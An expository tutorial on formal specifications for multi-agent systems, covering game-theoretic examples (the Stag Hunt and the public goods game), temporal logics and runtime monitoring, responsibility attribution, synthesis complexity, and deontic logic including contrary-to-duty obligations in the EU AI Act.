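# Formal specifications as constraints on multi-agent behaviour: temporal logic, norms and equilibrium conditions

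## Agents, runs, strategies and two example games

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers (robots, programs, people, firms) acting in a shared environment, where the result for each depends partly on the choices of the others. A formal specification for such a system is a statement in logic or mathematics that defines which group behaviour is acceptable. Engineers have long written specifications for single machines, for example that a lift must never move with its doors open. Groups need a wider range of specifications, because a designer may also care how the agents interact, such as whether they take turns, share a cost, or settle on an arrangement that none of them wants to leave.

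Chatterji and Acar (2024) define "formally-constrained" safe learning as the search for the best way to act "while maximally satisfying a set of formal specifications". In their paper, *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2025), these specifications can be temporal-logic formulae, social norms or equilibrium conditions. All three are older than the paper and come from different fields, among them program verification, the study of social and legal rules, and game theory. A few terms and two small games are enough to compare them.

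### The Stag Hunt and its vocabulary

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters simultaneously choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one hunter's payoff for each combination of choices.

| | Partner hunts the stag | Partner takes a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt the stag** | 5 | −1 |
| **Take a hare** | 3 | 2 |

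The payoffs follow Chatterji and Acar's version, in which each hunter gets 5 when both hunt the stag and 2 when both take hares. They also report a further equilibrium, worth 2.6 to each hunter, in which both go for the stag 60% of the time. The −1 and the 3 are the only values that fit those figures, as shown by the arithmetic below.

An agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it observes. A joint action is one action for each agent, so the Stag Hunt has four. The state describes everything in the environment that affects what can happen next. A single round of the Stag Hunt has only one state, but richer versions have many. Chatterji and Acar also use a grid version, which they adapted from earlier work by Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer. Two agents move around a five-by-five board that holds a stag and some plants, which replace the hares. The state is the position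 of everything on the board. Each agent can step in one of four directions or stay put, so there are 25 joint actions.

A run is the sequence of states a system passes through, together with the actions taken along the way. Chatterji and Acar have their agents play the plain Stag Hunt 25 times in a row, so a run of that game amounts to a list of 25 joint actions. There are 4²⁵ such lists, roughly a million billion. Even for a game this small, nobody could write down the acceptable runs one by one, which is a practical reason to describe them in a compact formal language.

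A policy is an agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action a in each state s, usually written π(a | s). Game theorists call this a strategy, which is pure if it picks one action with certainty and mixed if it randomises. A policy can respond only to what the modeller includes in the state. For instance, an agent that responds to its partner's last move needs a state that includes that move.

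A joint policy, which is one policy for each agent, determines the probability of every run when combined with the rules of the environment. Suppose each hunter independently goes for the stag with probability 0.6 in every round. They both hunt the stag in 36% of rounds and both take hares in 16%, so their choices match 52% of the time. The chance that they match in all 25 rounds is 0.52²⁵, or about eight in a hundred million.

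### Stochastic games and learning

The standard model of multi-agent behaviour is the stochastic game, a decision process with several actors. It consists of agents, states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how the state changes, and a reward function for each agent. At every step the agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the current state and joint action determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the usual setting for planning and learning by a single machine, and one with a single state is a simple game played repeatedly. In many stochastic games, each agent sees only part of the state and has to act on that partial view.

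Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The agent starts with some policy, often close to random, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. It gradually shifts probability towards the actions that have brought the most reward. It tries to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a single agent in a fixed environment, the value of an action under a given policy stays the same while the agent learns it. When several agents learn independently, each treating the others as part of the environment, that value can change. In the Stag Hunt, going for the stag yields an average of 4.4 a round against a partner who does so nine times in ten, but only 0.8 against a partner who does so three times in ten. If the partner is also learning, it may shift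 from the first pattern to the second while the agent is still gathering data, and the agent's past experience then misleads it. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, because the environment changes from the agent's point of view even though the rules of the game stay the same.

### Rewards and specifications

A reward function ranks runs by assigning each a number, while a specification divides them into those that satisfy it and those that do not.

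The specification "no agent ever hunts the stag alone" can rule out a run that earns an agent more than a run it allows. Suppose two agents, Ann and Ben, play 25 rounds. They hunt the stag together in 24 of them, and in the remaining round Ann hunts the stag while Ben takes a hare. Ann earns 24 × 5 − 1 = 119, whereas she would have earned 25 × 2 = 50 if both had taken hares throughout. The specification rules out the first run and allows the second. It also allows 25 rounds of successful stag hunting, which would earn Ann 125, but does not distinguish that run from 25 rounds of hares. Only the rewards do, which is why Chatterji and Acar's definition needs both the best policy and the specification.

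A designer could write the specification into the reward by subtracting a penalty K each time Ann hunts alone. The run with one slip then earns her 119 − K, which is less than 50 only if K is larger than 69. The right penalty therefore depends on every other reward, and the designer has to work it out in advance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article on blocking unsafe actions, also points out that penalties during training do not guarantee that an agent will avoid those actions later, even when it makes the best decisions it can with its current knowledge.

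A specification can be treated as a crude reward of 1 for every run that satisfies it and 0 for every other run. But the designer then has to assign the reward to whole runs or add enough memory to the state to tell, at each step, whether the run has already violated the specification. If the agents also have other rewards, the designer must still decide how to weigh a violation against them, which is again the problem of choosing K.

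A run either satisfies a specification or violates it, but a policy that randomises can produce runs of both kinds. The natural measure for a policy is the probability that the resulting run satisfies the specification. Two agents who always take hares are certain to satisfy "no agent ever hunts the stag alone". If both follow the 60/40 strategy for 25 rounds, the probability is about eight in a hundred million, as calculated earlier. The word "maximally" in Chatterji and Acar's definition allows for such degrees of satisfaction.

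### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, write sᵢ for agent i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of all the others, and uᵢ for agent i's expected payoff. The combination is an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative strategy tᵢ,

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The Stag Hunt has three equilibria, all of which can be found from the payoff table. Two are in pure strategies. If both agents hunt the stag, each gets 5 and would get 3 by switching to the hare. If both take hares, each gets 2 and would get −1 by switching to the stag. In both cases, neither agent gains by switching alone. If one hunts the stag and the other takes a hare, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because the stag hunter could switch and get 2 instead of −1, and the other agent could switch and get 5 instead of 3.

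The remaining equilibrium is mixed. An agent is willing to randomise only if both actions give it the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would simply take the better one. Let q be the probability that the partner hunts the stag. Then:

- hunting the stag earns 5q − 1(1 − q) = 6q − 1;
- taking a hare earns 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2.

The two are equal when 5q = 3, so q = 0.6, and each action is then worth 6 × 0.6 − 1 = 2.6. Chatterji and Acar report the same figures. Working backwards from them also gives two of the payoffs. For hunting the stag to be worth 2.6 against a partner who hunts it 60% of the time, the lone hunter's payoff x must satisfy 0.6 × 5 + 0.4x = 2.6, so x = −1. For the hare to be worth the same, its payoff y against a partner who hunts the stag must satisfy 0.6y + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so y = 3. These payoffs also fit the order that Chatterji and Acar require of any Stag Hunt,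 in which a joint hunt has the highest payoff, a lone hunt has the lowest, and taking a hare while the partner hunts the stag has at least as high a payoff as taking one when both do.

The mixed equilibrium is unstable. If the partner's probability of hunting the stag rises even slightly above 0.6, the stag becomes strictly better, and if it falls slightly below, the hare does. An agent that keeps adjusting to what it sees will therefore tend to move away from the 60/40 mix towards one of the pure equilibria.

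An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Two agents who always take hares are in equilibrium and earn 2 each. They would earn 5 each if both hunted the stag, but neither can bring that about alone. The hare is also the cautious choice. Against a partner equally likely to choose either, it earns 2.5 on average, while the stag earns 2. Rationality alone therefore does not determine which outcome the agents reach, and small features of how they learn can strongly affect it. In a simulated repeated Stag Hunt, *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) found that agents who did not know the payoffs reached the better outcome when they learned slowly and were prone to mistakes.

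### The public goods game

In the Stag Hunt the best outcome for the group is at least an equilibrium. The public goods game can take even that away. Each of n agents holds some coins, cᵢ for agent i, and either contributes all of them to a common pot or keeps them. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and shares the result equally among all the agents, including those who gave nothing. Agent i's payoff is

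rᵢ = (f / n) × Σⱼ cⱼI(aⱼ) + cᵢ(1 − I(aᵢ)),

where I(aⱼ) is 1 if agent j contributes and 0 if it does not. The sum is the size of the pot, and the last term is whatever agent i kept for itself.

Each coin an agent contributes becomes f coins for the group, of which the contributor gets back f/n. Contributing makes the group richer if f is above 1, but makes the contributor richer only if f is above n. When f is between 1 and n, each agent does better by keeping its coins whatever the others do, but if all agents keep their coins, they all end up poorer than if everyone had contributed. With two agents, two coins each and f = 1.5, the payoffs are as follows:

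| | Partner contributes | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Keep** | 3.5 | 2 |

In the only equilibrium, both agents keep their coins and have 2 each, although they could have had 3 each. Chatterji and Acar call this range of f "mixed-motive" because private and common interests conflict. The term does not imply that the agents should randomise, since keeping is strictly better whichever choice the partner makes.

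Their experiments use an extended version in which f varies. Before each round, the game draws a new f from a normal distribution with mean μ, and the agents see the value before they choose. With two agents, a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, f exceeds 2 in about 31% of rounds, and in those rounds each agent is individually better off contributing. Agents that play the equilibrium of each round will contribute in those rounds and keep their coins in the others, while agents that play the equilibrium of the average game, with f fixed at 1.5, will never contribute. A specification that requires "equilibrium play" is therefore incomplete unless it states which game the equilibrium is for.

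### Three kinds of specification

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula for the Stag Hunt might use "always" to require that if one agent hunts the stag, the other hunts it in the same round. This restates the earlier ban on hunting alone, and anyone with a record of the run can check it round by round.

A norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission that agents can violate without the system breaking down. For example, an agent ought to hunt the stag if its partner hunted it in the last round. An agent that takes a hare instead violates the norm and may be sanctioned, but the round still counts and the game continues.

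An equilibrium condition applies to the agents' strategies. It might require that they form a Nash equilibrium or, more narrowly, the one in which both agents always hunt the stag. A record of the run, even one with 25 successful hunts, is not enough to check this, because the condition also depends on what each agent would have earned by acting differently.

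## Temporal-logic formulae as constraints on joint behaviour

Rules about waiting and taking turns connect one moment to another, so they need more operators than "always", which was enough for the ban on hunting the stag alone. For example, two robots share a passage that has room for only one. The system's designer wants the robots never to be inside together and any robot that asks to enter to get in eventually. A robot that asks while the other is inside should wait until the other has left.

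### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a language for stating requirements on systems that keep running and respond to their surroundings. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run. It is built from propositions, which are true or false in each state. Here ask₁ means that robot 1 is outside and asking to enter, in₁ means that it is inside, and ask₂ and in₂ mean the same for robot 2. The connectives ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then".

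Let σ be a run with states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and let σₖ be the part of it that begins at sₖ. A proposition is true of σ if it is true in s₀. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, gives these truth conditions for the temporal operators:

- X φ ("next φ") is true of σ if φ is true of σ₁.
- F φ ("eventually φ") is true of σ if φ is true of σₖ for some k ≥ 0.
- G φ ("always φ") is true of σ if φ is true of σₖ for every k ≥ 0.
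- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true of σ if, for some k ≥ 0, ψ is true of σₖ and φ is true of σⱼ for every j < k.

"Eventually" includes the present, since k can be 0. Runs in LTL are infinite, so a modeller represents a finished task with a final state that repeats forever. A system satisfies a formula if all its runs do.

The designer's wishes become three formulae:

- the exclusion rule, G ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂);
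- the entry rule, G(ask₁ → F in₁) ∧ G(ask₂ → F in₂);
- the waiting rule, G((ask₂ ∧ in₁) → (¬in₂ U ¬in₁)), plus the same formula with the robots swapped.

In the following run, both robots ask at the same time and robot 1 goes first.

| Time | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Both inside? | Unmet requests | Waiting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | away | away | no | none | does not apply |
| 1 | asking | asking | no | both robots' | does not apply |
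| 2 | inside | asking | no | robot 2's | robot 2 must stay out, and does |
| 3 | inside | asking | no | robot 2's | robot 2 must stay out, and does |
| 4 | away | asking | no | robot 2's | robot 1 has left, so the wait is over |
| 5 | away | inside | no | none | does not apply |
| 6, 7, … | away | away | no | none | does not apply |

The exclusion rule is true because no state has both robots inside. The entry rule is true because robot 1 requests entry at time 1 and enters at time 2, while robot 2 requests entry at times 1 to 4 and enters at time 5. The condition of the waiting rule holds at times 2 and 3. Robot 1 is next outside at time 4, and robot 2 stays out until then. All three formulae are therefore true of this run.

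Now suppose that robot 2 enters at time 3 while robot 1 is still there, and that both leave for good at time 4. The exclusion rule and the waiting rule are false, but the entry rule is true because both robots entered. Suppose instead that robot 1 enters at time 2 and never leaves, while robot 2 keeps requesting entry. The exclusion rule is true and the entry rule is false. The waiting rule is also false, even though robot 2 waits, because "until" requires the awaited event to happen.

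A weaker operator, W, makes φ W ψ true if φ U ψ is true or φ holds forever. With W in place of U, the waiting rule would be true of the run in which robot 1 never leaves. The rule would also be redundant, since the exclusion rule already keeps robot 2 out while robot 1 is inside. U adds only the requirement that robot 1 leave, although the waiting rule looks like an instruction to robot 2.

### Safety, liveness and monitors

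A property is a safety property if every violation can be detected from a finite beginning of the run. The exclusion rule is a safety property because a single state with both robots inside violates it. A liveness property can never be refuted by a finite beginning, because every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. The entry rule is a liveness property because robot 2 may still get in, however long it has waited. The terms describe only how a property can fail, so "robot 1 never sounds its horn" is also a safety property.

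Some properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. The waiting rule, for example, can fail at a definite moment, when a robot enters too early, or because a robot waits forever. The rule is equivalent to the conjunction of its weaker version with W, which is a safety property, and the liveness property that a robot inside eventually leaves if the other is asking. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property of infinite runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a new, computer-checked proof.

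The distinction matters for a runtime monitor, a program that reads the states of a run as they occur and outputs a verdict after each one. In the three-valued scheme that Amjad and colleagues analyse, the verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise.

| Property | When the verdict is "true" | When the verdict is "false" |
|---|---|---|
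| Exclusion rule | never | once both robots are inside |
| Entry rule | never | never |
| Waiting rule | never | once a waiting robot enters too early |
| F in₂, "robot 2 eventually enters" | once robot 2 is inside | never |
| ¬in₂ U ¬in₁, judged from one moment on | once robot 1 is outside | if robot 2 enters first |

Amjad and colleagues prove the result for the entry rule in its general form, "every request is eventually acknowledged". Any finite run can still be continued so that it violates the formula, by endless requests with no acknowledgement, or so that it satisfies the formula, by endless acknowledgements. A monitor's verdict therefore stays "?" forever, which makes it useless for this property.

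*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a more informative scheme that splits "?" into two verdicts. A monitor can output "presumably true" for a safety property that has not yet failed, and "presumably false" for something that should happen but has not. This helps an operator watching a screen, but either verdict may still change. Adding a deadline gives a firmer answer. If robot 2 must enter within three steps of asking, the rule becomes a safety property, and a monitor would output "false" at time 4 of the orderly run above. With a deadline of four steps, the same run passes. The designer has to choose the number without guidance from the original rule. In an experiment of fixed length, such as 25 rounds of the Stag Hunt, the last round serves as a deadline. A variant called LTLf evaluates formulae on completed finite runs, where "eventually" means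 "by the end of the run".

A monitor may also have a model of the system, and may see only part of what happens. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a monitor for a particular agent, which outputs "true" or "false" only when that agent's observations and the model are enough to decide whether the formula holds. If robot 1 breaks down in the passage and the model contains no way to move it, a monitor that detects the breakdown can output "false" for the entry rule while robot 2 is still asking to enter. A monitor that reads only robot 2's sensors may have to output "?" after robot 2 enters, because it cannot tell whether robot 1 had left. Monitors can also be large. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives the size of the standard construction for LTL as doubly exponential in the length of the formula, meaning that the exponent itself can grow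 exponentially.

### What can happen, and who can bring it about

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, so LTL cannot express that something is possible. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because its formulae are true or false of a state and quantify over the runs that start there. Every temporal operator in CTL comes directly after a quantifier, either A ("on every run from here") or E ("on some run from here"). So AG φ is true in a state if φ holds at every point of every run from that state, and EF φ is true if at least one run from that state reaches a state where φ holds.

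In CTL the exclusion rule is AG ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂), the entry rule for robot 2 is AG(ask₂ → AF in₂), and its waiting rule is AG((ask₂ ∧ in₁) → A(¬in₂ U ¬in₁)). A new kind of rule is AG EF in₂, which requires that robot 2 always have some way of getting in later. It is true if robot 1 is free to leave at any time, even if it never does. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) uses a similar example in which two agents want a resource that only one can hold, and the holder can keep it or give it away. From every state there is a run on which a given agent gets the resource, but neither agent is guaranteed to get it.

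Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) replaces CTL's path quantifiers A and E with a quantifier over what a group of agents can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the members of the coalition C have strategies, one each, that together guarantee ψ whatever the other agents do. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) illustrates the difference with a computer in which no processor should permanently lose access to a memory cell. A CTL formula can require that the processors always be able to cooperate so that processor a gets access. The ATL version requires that a be able to get access even if the others do not cooperate.

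To see this in the passage, leave requests aside and let each robot choose at every step whether to be inside or outside at the next. There are then four states, with four joint actions in each. If both robots start outside:

- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂) is true, because robot 1 can stay outside forever;
- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F in₁ is true, because robot 1 can simply go in;
- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F(in₁ ∧ ¬in₂) is false, because robot 2 can go in at the same moment and stay there;
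- ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩F(in₁ ∧ ¬in₂) is true, because together they can let robot 1 go first.

Robot 1 has a strategy to avoid a collision and a strategy to enter, but no single strategy that guarantees both. In ATL, "can do φ" and "can do ψ" together are therefore weaker than "can do φ and ψ". A larger logic, ATL*, allows a whole LTL formula after the coalition, so a formula can require one strategy to meet several temporal requirements together.

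ATL also expresses which robot can enforce the waiting rule. If robot 1 starts inside and robot 2 outside, robot 1 can guarantee ¬in₂ U ¬in₁ by leaving at the next step, but robot 2 cannot guarantee it because robot 1 may never leave.

### Probability thresholds

Robots with noisy sensors or randomised policies rarely satisfy a formula on every run. Probabilistic temporal logics add an operator such as P≥0.99[ψ], which is true in a state if a run starting there satisfies ψ with probability at least 0.99. When the agents' policies are fixed, this operator sets a minimum for the measure from the previous section, the probability that a run satisfies the specification.

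A threshold affects safety and liveness differently. Suppose each crossing carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision. The probability of 100 crossings without a collision is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99005, which just meets a threshold of 0.99. For 101 crossings it is about 0.98995, which does not. Over an endless series of crossings it is zero, so P≥0.99[G ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂)] is false however small the risk per crossing. A usable version of the formula has to limit the number of crossings or the length of time.

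A probability threshold makes a liveness requirement easier to meet. If robot 1 leaves the passage with probability 0.1 at each step, there is a run on which it never leaves, so AF ¬in₁ is false. But that run has probability zero, so P≥0.99[F ¬in₁] is true. Robot 1 leaves within 44 steps with probability just over 0.99.

The probability threshold can also come after a coalition operator. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥0.99[ψ] requires robot 1 to have a strategy that makes ψ hold with probability at least 0.99, whatever robot 2 does. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) applies a probabilistic version of ATL to rocket flight.

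### Which robot is at fault?

The exclusion rule is false whenever both robots are inside, but it does not identify which robot is at fault. The formula is symmetric in the two robots, and it is false whether robot 2 entered while robot 1 was already inside or both entered together.

If a robot is responsible whenever it could have prevented the collision, both robots are responsible. In the run where robot 2 pushes in at time 3, robot 2 could have stayed out, and robot 1 could have left one step earlier with robot 2's behaviour held fixed. Asking which robot can cause a collision by itself does not help either, since neither can if the other keeps out of the way. Alur and colleagues make the general point that a rule can fail even if no component can break it alone.

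Work on responsibility makes such tests precise. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) gives algorithms that attribute outcomes over finite runs to agents' choices of strategy. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) reports that attribution is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The record may also omit information needed to assign blame. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) considers two factory robots that have to lift packages together. A robot that fails to help gets a second chance. If robot 0 tries to lift twice and robot 1 does nothing, a list of successful actions contains no lift, and it would look the same if robot 0 had been the idle one. To assign blame, Kharraz and colleagues therefore keep a separate record of what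 each robot attempted and attach each requirement to a named robot.

For the passage, a designer can split the exclusion rule into a local constraint for each robot:

- robot 1: G((¬in₁ ∧ in₂) → X ¬in₁), or "if you are outside and robot 2 is inside, do not enter at the next step";
- robot 2: G((¬in₂ ∧ (in₁ ∨ ask₁)) → X ¬in₂), or "if you are outside and robot 1 is inside or asking, do not enter at the next step".

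Suppose that both robots start outside and that a robot can enter only directly after asking. If both constraints hold, the robots cannot collide. A collision would require one robot to join the other inside, which its own constraint forbids, or both to enter at once. If both entered at once, both would have been asking just before, and robot 2's constraint would have kept it out. Every collision can now be traced to a robot that broke its own constraint. When both enter together, that robot is robot 2, because the designer gave robot 1 priority. The exclusion rule did not include that priority.

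The split forbids some harmless runs, such as one in which robot 2 enters at the same step as robot 1 leaves. It can also leave robot 2 waiting forever, because robot 2 must always give way if robot 1 asks again each time it leaves. The entry rule then fails even though both robots obey their constraints, so neither is at fault. Alternating priority would solve this, but both robots would have to keep track of whose turn it is. The split also requires robot 2 to detect robot 1's requests, which the joint formula did not require.

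Instead of asking the robots to obey, a designer can take the forbidden actions away. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, extend ATL with operators that grant actions to agents or remove them, in whichever states meet a condition. In their notation, the split becomes

[in₂ : enter → {1}, in₁ ∨ ask₁ : enter → {2}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂).

The part in square brackets removes the action "enter" from robot 1 in states where robot 2 is inside, and from robot 2 in states where robot 1 is inside or asking. The rest of the formula has an empty coalition, so it requires that there be no collision whatever the robots then do. If a removal would leave an agent with no actions in a state, the agent keeps all its actions there. Galimullin and colleagues show that such removals can represent social laws from earlier work on norms, which the next section covers.

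Their own example has two robots carrying an oxygen tank between a salon, a warm balcony and a patient's room arranged in a circle. The tank moves only if both robots go the same way. One of them cannot turn right, so they can get from the salon to the patient only by going left twice, across the balcony. Granting that robot the action "right" lets them arrive in one step. Removing "left" from the other robot whenever it is outside the patient's room then ensures they do not cross the balcony first.

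The new action is not enough if the robots are unsure where they are. One cannot tell the salon from the balcony, and the other cannot tell the salon from the patient's room, so neither can work out which way to go. The solution is to grant the action only in the salon and to tell both robots this condition. They can then infer from the grant that they are in the salon, and they have a strategy they can follow.

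### The cost of checking and synthesis

Model checking computes whether a given model satisfies a formula. For ATL, it works backwards from the goal. To find the states where ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F(in₁ ∧ ¬in₂) is true in the four-state passage, the algorithm starts with the state in which robot 1 is inside alone, then looks for states from which robot 1 can force that state to come next. It finds none, because robot 2 can always choose to be inside, so the search ends with only the starting state. For the coalition of both robots, the first pass adds the other three states.

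The worst-case costs vary widely. CTL* in the table combines temporal operators and quantifiers freely and so contains both LTL and CTL.

| Logic | Worst-case cost of model checking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | polynomial time | Ågotnes and colleagues |
| CTL* | PSPACE-complete: polynomial memory, but possibly exponential time | Ågotnes and colleagues |
| ATL | time proportional to the size of the model and the length of the formula | Alur and colleagues |
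| ATL with granting and removal of actions | polynomial time | Galimullin and colleagues |
| ATL* | doubly exponential time | Alur and colleagues |
| ATL when agents see only part of the state | generally undecidable: no algorithm handles every case | Alur and colleagues |

Checking CTL and ATL formulae is fast only relative to the size of the model, which grows quickly with the number of agents. If each robot can be away, asking or inside, two robots have 9 joint states and twenty have about 3.5 billion. The problem in the last row is undecidable when strategies may depend on everything an agent has seen so far. If they may depend only on what it sees now, the problem is decidable, though still harder than for ordinary ATL. Finding a suitable change to the robots' actions is also harder than checking one. Galimullin and colleagues prove that deciding whether some update of limited size makes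 a formula true is NP-complete.

Synthesis is the problem of finding strategies that guarantee a formula, given only the formula. For one controller facing an unpredictable environment, algorithms solve this for any LTL formula in doubly exponential time. For several controllers, Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide, for every LTL formula, whether suitable programs exist. This holds even for two programs that receive different inputs and cannot communicate, as with the two robots if each had a camera at its own end of the passage and no radio. Particular formulae may still be easy. For example, the robots can satisfy the three passage rules without communicating if they follow a timetable with a slot for each.

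*Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2005) shows that synthesis is undecidable if and only if the arrangement of programs contains an "information fork", in which two programs each receive information from the environment that the other cannot work out. Sending both camera feeds to both robots would remove the fork. So would arranging the programs in a chain, where only the first receives outside input and each passes messages to the next, because they could then be ordered from best to least informed. Small changes can matter, since synthesis is decidable for four programs in a two-way ring but undecidable for five. Where there is a fork, designers can still use bounded synthesis, which *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes as well suited to finding small solutions, although it cannot settle every case.

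Synthesis from LTL can remain undecidable even when the programs can communicate over a radio link. Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, prove this for two programs that in each round send each other everything they have seen so far, over a link that may lose one of the two messages but never both. A sender cannot tell whether its latest message arrived, and this uncertainty accumulates. Each round has three possible outcomes, so there are 3ʳ possible histories after r rounds. The proof uses the programs' outputs across all these histories to store the unbounded counters of a simple computer whose halting problem no algorithm can solve.

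Bollig and colleagues also show that synthesis is decidable exactly when the pattern of message loss lets the two programs repeatedly agree on a common value within a fixed number of rounds. The robots could agree in a single round if they had an instant, reliable report of which messages had arrived. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that synthesis is decidable with such reports, even though the link loses just as many messages.

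## Obligation, permission and violation: what a norm adds to a formula

Once both robots have been in the passage together, the exclusion rule G ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂) is false of the run whatever they do afterwards, whether one of them backs out at once or both stay for an hour. Rules for people usually distinguish between such cases. A driver who hits a parked car has already done something wrong, but still has to stop and leave a name, and it matters legally whether the driver does so. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, deals with rules that continue to apply after someone has broken them.

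### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Standard deontic logic adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. The formula Op means that p is obligatory, and the other notions follow from it:

- p is forbidden if O¬p is true;
- p is permitted, written Pp, if O¬p is false.

Permission is therefore the dual of obligation, with Pp equivalent to ¬O¬p and Op equivalent to ¬P¬p. "Eventually" and "always" are also duals in LTL, since F φ is equivalent to ¬G¬φ.

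The usual semantics, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), gives each possible world a non-empty set of acceptable worlds. Op (p is obligatory) is true in a world if p is true in all its acceptable worlds, and Pp (p is permitted) is true if p is true in at least one of them. Whatever is obligatory is therefore also permitted, and Op and O¬p cannot both be true. A violation occurs when Op is true in a world where p is false, which is possible because a world need not be among its own acceptable worlds.

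A physical or programmed constraint rules out this combination. If a designer removes the action "enter" from a robot whenever the other robot is inside, as in the last section, the robot cannot break the rule, and the model does not need to represent breaches. A norm leaves the action available but classifies it as illegal. For Governatori, the main difference between norms and other constraints is that agents can violate a norm without making the system inconsistent.

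Permission in standard deontic logic is only the absence of a prohibition, which logicians call weak permission. Legislators also grant strong permissions, which are explicit and often serve as exceptions to a ban. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) gives the example of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which prohibits credit activities without a licence and then lists cases in which they are allowed anyway. Nobody can violate either kind of permission, so someone who may lend money breaks no rule by never doing so.

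### Duties that arise from a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation is an obligation that applies if someone has broken, or will break, another one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses an example about a promise. On Monday Ann promises to help Ben on Friday, and the two of them always meet on Saturday. Let k mean that she keeps the promise and a that she apologises on Saturday. Four statements seem to be true together:

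1. Ann ought to keep her promise: Ok.
2. It ought to be that if she keeps it, she does not apologise: O(k → ¬a).
3. If she does not keep it, she ought to apologise: ¬k → Oa.
4. She does not keep it: ¬k.

In standard deontic logic the four statements are contradictory. By statements 1 and 2, Ann keeps her promise and does not apologise in every acceptable world, so O¬a is true. By statements 3 and 4, Oa is true. Rewriting one of the conditionals in the same form as the other removes the contradiction but makes the rewritten statement redundant. If statement 3 becomes O(¬k → a), it follows from statement 1 alone, because no acceptable world contains a broken promise. "If Ann breaks her promise, she ought to steal Ben's bicycle" would also follow. If statement 2 becomes k → O¬a, it follows from statement 4 alone.

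Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963, and deontic logicians now almost all accept that the standard system cannot represent the conditional in statement 3. Many replace it with a two-place operator, O(q | p), for "if p, then it ought to be that q". They disagree about when such a conditional yields an unconditional duty. Some say p has to be true, and others say p has to be obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that allowing both inferences without restriction brings the contradiction back, since Ann would again have to apologise and not apologise.

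Adding time solves the puzzle about the promise. Ann's duty to help Ben applies while she still can, and her duty to apologise applies only afterwards. But some contrary-to-duty obligations apply at the moment of the breach. In the "gentle murder" example, killing is forbidden, but anyone who kills must kill gently. Killing gently is a way of killing, so a murderer seems obliged to kill and, at the same time, obliged not to.

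Contrary-to-duty obligations are common in legislation. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and under Article 20 a provider with reason to think that one of its systems does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) encodes parts of the Act for automated theorem provers. Standard deontic logic was adequate for the prohibited practices in Article 5, but the contrary-to-duty obligations required a two-place operator. Other features of the text are harder to represent. The duty in Article 20 depends on what the provider believes, or has reason to believe, rather than on whether the system complies. In Article 36, one agent's breach creates a duty for another: if an organisation that assesses AI systems stops meeting its own requirements, the authority that appointed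 it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment. Lawniczak and Benzmüller tried a flexible way of attaching duties to particular agents, but it did not handle contrary-to-duty obligations well.

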